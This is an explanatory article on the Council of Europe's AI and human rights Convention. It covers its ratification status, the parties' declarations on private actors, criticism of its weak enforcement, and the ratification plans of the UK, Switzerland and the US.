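At least four more signatories must ratify the Convention before it can enter into force. Because the EU is not a member state of the Council of Europe, three of them must come from the 15 member states that have signed. Even if all four deposited their instruments of ratification in December 2026, the Convention would not enter into force until 1 April 2027.

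The United Kingdom, France, Norway and Moldova have not ratified the treaty, and France, like every other EU member state, has not signed it. At least one online account has wrongly reported that the treaty would take effect on 1 November 2025 after ratifications by countries including these four. The claim appears in an update, dated August 2025, at the top of Werner (2024), *Council of Europe Opens Historic AI and Human Rights Treaty for Signatures*, a news story on the website of the AI auditing company BABL AI. The story itself described the Vilnius signing accurately. The November date may look convincing because it follows from the treaty's formula if the final ratification came in July 2025, but no signatory had ratified by then.

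### What each party must declare about companies

A government that ratifies must also decide how to treat private actors. Article 3(1)(b) of the Convention, which Rotenberg reprints, requires each party to "address risks and impacts" from private actors' AI activities in a way that conforms with the treaty's object and purpose. The party must declare how it intends to do this when it signs or ratifies. It can either apply Chapters II to VI to private actors or take "other appropriate measures", a phrase the Convention does not define. Those chapters contain the Convention's general obligations and principles and its rules on remedies, risk management and oversight. Parties may amend their declarations at any time, but they may not use either option to limit their existing international human rights obligations.

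The treaty places the duty to address the risks on governments, and a company's obligations depend on the law or policy its government adopts. European Interest incorrectly described companies themselves as responsible under the treaty.

Governments have no such choice about companies that act on behalf of public authorities, since Article 3(1)(a) applies the Convention to them in full. This caused some confusion in the House of Lords on 15 October 2024 (Hansard, 2024). Lord Browne of Ladyton said that the discretion extended to private actors "operating at the state's behest", and asked what the treaty would mean for firms supplying facial recognition software to the Home Office and police. Lord Vallance, the science minister, replied that the treaty covers the public sector "when using the private sector". A firm that only sells software to the police might not be acting on their behalf,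 but the police are a public authority, so the Convention would cover their use of the software unless national security was at stake.

Three signatories have made declarations. Norway's, made on the day it signed, commits it to apply Chapters II to VI to private actors but does not identify the laws that will do this. Norway will probably rely on the EU's AI Act, because it adopts much of the EU's single-market law as a member of the European Economic Area.

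Ukraine chose "other appropriate measures" when it signed in May 2025. Its declaration largely repeats the treaty's wording and names no measure, so other parties cannot tell from it what Ukrainian companies will have to do. The digital ministry's plan to introduce the HUDERIA assessment method gives a better idea. Ukraine also declared that the Convention will not apply to territory under Russian occupation until the war ends and Ukraine regains control of its borders and restores constitutional order in that territory. Under the explanatory report, such an exclusion needs a valid reason, and Ukraine has one because it cannot enforce its laws there.

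When it ratified the Convention, the EU declared that it will apply Chapters II to VI to private actors "through the implementation of" the AI Act, and that other EU laws may contribute. This is the most informative of the three declarations because it names a law with detailed duties and penalties. It is also narrower than Norway's. It covers companies that place AI systems on the EU market, make them available or use them there, while the Convention covers activities throughout a system's life cycle. A company that built a system in the EU solely for customers elsewhere would apparently fall outside the declaration, though the EU would still have the general duty to address the risks.

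The AI Act also concentrates its requirements on systems it classes as high-risk. For other systems that could significantly affect human rights, the EU may have to rely on its data protection and anti-discrimination laws. The Conference of the Parties could consider whether those laws are enough.

The remaining 18 signatories, including the United Kingdom, the United States, Canada, Japan and Switzerland, have made no declaration. They do not have to make one until they ratify.

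### Is the Convention too weak?

Much of the criticism at the time of the signing concerned this choice. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first ‘binding’ treaty on AI and human rights* reported the view of Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, who argued that the treaty was not especially binding because it was opt-in, although its signatories called it binding. He thought the national security exemption weakened it further, and gave the example of Israel's use of AI to select targets in Gaza, which the treaty would not affect.

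Reiners is right about the example, although the simpler reason is that the Convention does not cover national defence. According to the American Society of International Law, the European Network of National Human Rights Institutions, which brings together European countries' official human rights bodies, has criticised that exclusion. For military AI, Vallance pointed the Lords to REAIM, a separate forum the UK co-hosted in September 2024. Armed forces must still comply with the laws of war and human rights law, but the Convention gives them no further duties.

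The rules on companies are only partly opt-in. A party can decline to apply the Convention's own provisions to companies, but it must still take "appropriate" measures to address the risks they create. Those measures could range from a statute with fines to an industry code. Since the Convention sets no minimum, it would be hard to show that a party had done too little.

Lawyers at Bird & Bird concluded that the treaty's impact could be limited because its reporting duty comes with "no strict enforcement criteria".

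Courts might supply some of the missing enforcement. The American Society of International Law suggests that the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against all 46 member states, may draw on the Convention when it interprets human rights law. The court has done this with other treaties, and in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey*, a 2008 case on trade union rights, it took account of provisions that Turkey had not accepted. It might likewise cite the AI Convention against a state that has signed but not ratified it, or has never signed it. But the court has no jurisdiction over complaints against the United States, Canada or Japan.

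The main defence of the flexible wording is that it let countries with very different legal systems join. Browne told the Lords, without offering evidence, that negotiators made the rule on companies discretionary "at the insistence of the United States". Vallance neither confirmed nor denied this. The claim fits the State Department's statement at the signing, which left out companies.

The signatures partly support this defence, since five of the 11 non-member states that took part in the negotiation have signed. But the other six had the same flexibility and have not signed, so flexibility alone was not enough. No one can know whether the five would have refused a stricter text. None of the five has ratified or declared how it will treat companies, so the concession has not yet produced a binding commitment from any country outside Europe.

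The declarations support the critics' case less than the critics might have expected. Two of the three commit to applying the Convention's own provisions to private actors, and one of those two comes from the EU, whose law covers 27 countries. But three declarations are a small and unrepresentative sample. The EU already had the AI Act, and Norway could expect to adopt it, so neither gave up much. The critics worry about governments that have no such law and do not want one, so the American, British and Japanese declarations, if they ever come, will be a much better test.

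### National plans for ratification

British ministers have avoided giving a date for ratification. In October 2024 Vallance told the Lords that the government would bring the Convention forward "in the usual way", with wide consultation, and that this would "not happen overnight". When asked whether the planned AI bill would put the treaty into law, he called the bill "a different proposition".

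The Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones has since asked about ratification at least twice. On 3 February 2026 he asked when the UK would ratify the treaty and how it planned to implement it. In Hansard's *AI Superintelligence Debate* (2026), Lord Leong, replying for the government, listed the international bodies the UK works with, including the Council of Europe, but answered neither question.

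Clement-Jones tried again on 23 June, reminding ministers of their 2024 promise to enhance existing law after ratification. Baroness Lloyd of Effra, a technology minister, replied that the Convention "is flexible and does not create new human rights obligations", according to Hansard's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). She said states have broad discretion over how to implement it, "including sector-led regulation", which is the UK's existing approach.

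Lloyd's description of the treaty is fair, but the emphasis had moved a long way from that promise. The shift suggests that the UK would choose "other appropriate measures" for companies and rely on its current regulators. If ministers believe that those arrangements already satisfy the Convention, it is hard to see what is holding up ratification. Parliamentary procedure is not much of an obstacle, because the government only has to lay the treaty before both Houses for 21 sitting days and can then ratify it if neither has voted against, although the American Society of International Law expected a vote in Parliament.

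*Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, gives a reason to doubt that current law is enough. In September the committee called the legal landscape "patchy and confused". It found that no single body coordinates AI regulation, and that the gaps will leave some people harmed by AI without redress. Its examples included the profiling of prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people. The Convention would apply in full to a prison service, and requires parties to provide effective remedies and independent oversight. If the committee is right, the UK would probably need to change its law, or at least its regulators' powers, to comply.

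Switzerland has the clearest plan, but it is behind schedule. Its government decided in February 2025 to ratify the convention, and the Swiss Federal Chancellery's *Regulation of AI* gave the end of 2026 as the deadline for starting consultation on a draft bill. By 28 October 2026 the date had moved to spring 2027, according to the Swiss Federal Office of Communications' *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The bill will cover transparency, data protection, non-discrimination, supervision and risk assessment. The government wants most amendments to be sector-specific, with general rules only in areas central to fundamental rights.

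After the consultation, the government will have to revise the bill and take it through both chambers of parliament. Opponents could then force a referendum by collecting 50,000 signatures. Switzerland therefore looks unlikely to ratify the convention before 2028.

The Swiss plan also shows what "other appropriate measures" could mean. Alongside the bill, officials are drawing up a programme of industry standards, guidelines, sectoral dialogues and voluntary commitments. An advisory board chaired by Albert Rösti, the minister who signed the Convention, discussed such measures in February 2026, according to the Swiss government's *Digital Switzerland Advisory Board* (2026). The communications office has since issued a guide to writing an AI code of conduct, with model text at three levels of detail. Switzerland intends to combine these measures, which a critic could call self-regulation, with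 binding law. It is the only signatory known to be drafting a bill specifically to carry out the Convention.

Norway, Ukraine, Canada and Japan do not appear to have published a date for ratification. In Norway, Ukraine and Japan, the national parliament would normally have to approve a treaty of this kind, while the Canadian government normally lays treaties before the House of Commons for 21 sitting days. Norway has already decided how it will treat companies. The UK has given no date and Switzerland is probably more than a year from ratifying, so the three ratifications needed from member states may have to come from Norway, Ukraine or the smaller signatories.

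### The American signature under Trump

The United States signed under President Biden, four and a half months before Donald Trump returned to office. The Trump administration does not appear to have said publicly whether it stands by the signature. In October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database still listed the signature, and the "Renunciation" column was blank. The blank is weak evidence of American policy, because the column is grouped with those for ratification and termination and may cover only parties that withdraw, and the United States is not a party.

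The US administration is not publicly known to have sent a letter renouncing the signature, as John Bolton did for the Rome Statute. The signature therefore seems to stand, along with the duty under customary international law not to defeat the treaty's purpose. The administration's silence does not amount to withdrawal or support.

Part of the US case for signing has weakened. According to Rotenberg, the State Department argued in 2024 that the Convention matched existing American policy, including executive orders and the White House budget office's guidance on federal agencies' use of AI. Trump revoked the most important of those orders, which Biden had issued in October 2023, when he returned to office in January 2025. Ratification would normally need the support of two thirds of the senators voting, and there is no sign that the administration has sought it.

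Rotenberg, who took part in the drafting, expected the United States to have a large influence on whether other non-member states signed and ratified, as it had with the Council of Europe's convention on cybercrime, which now has 76 parties. Despite the United States' silence, Canada and Japan signed three weeks after Trump took office, and Uruguay followed that September. Ratification requires more of a government than signing does, and no non-member state has ratified so far.
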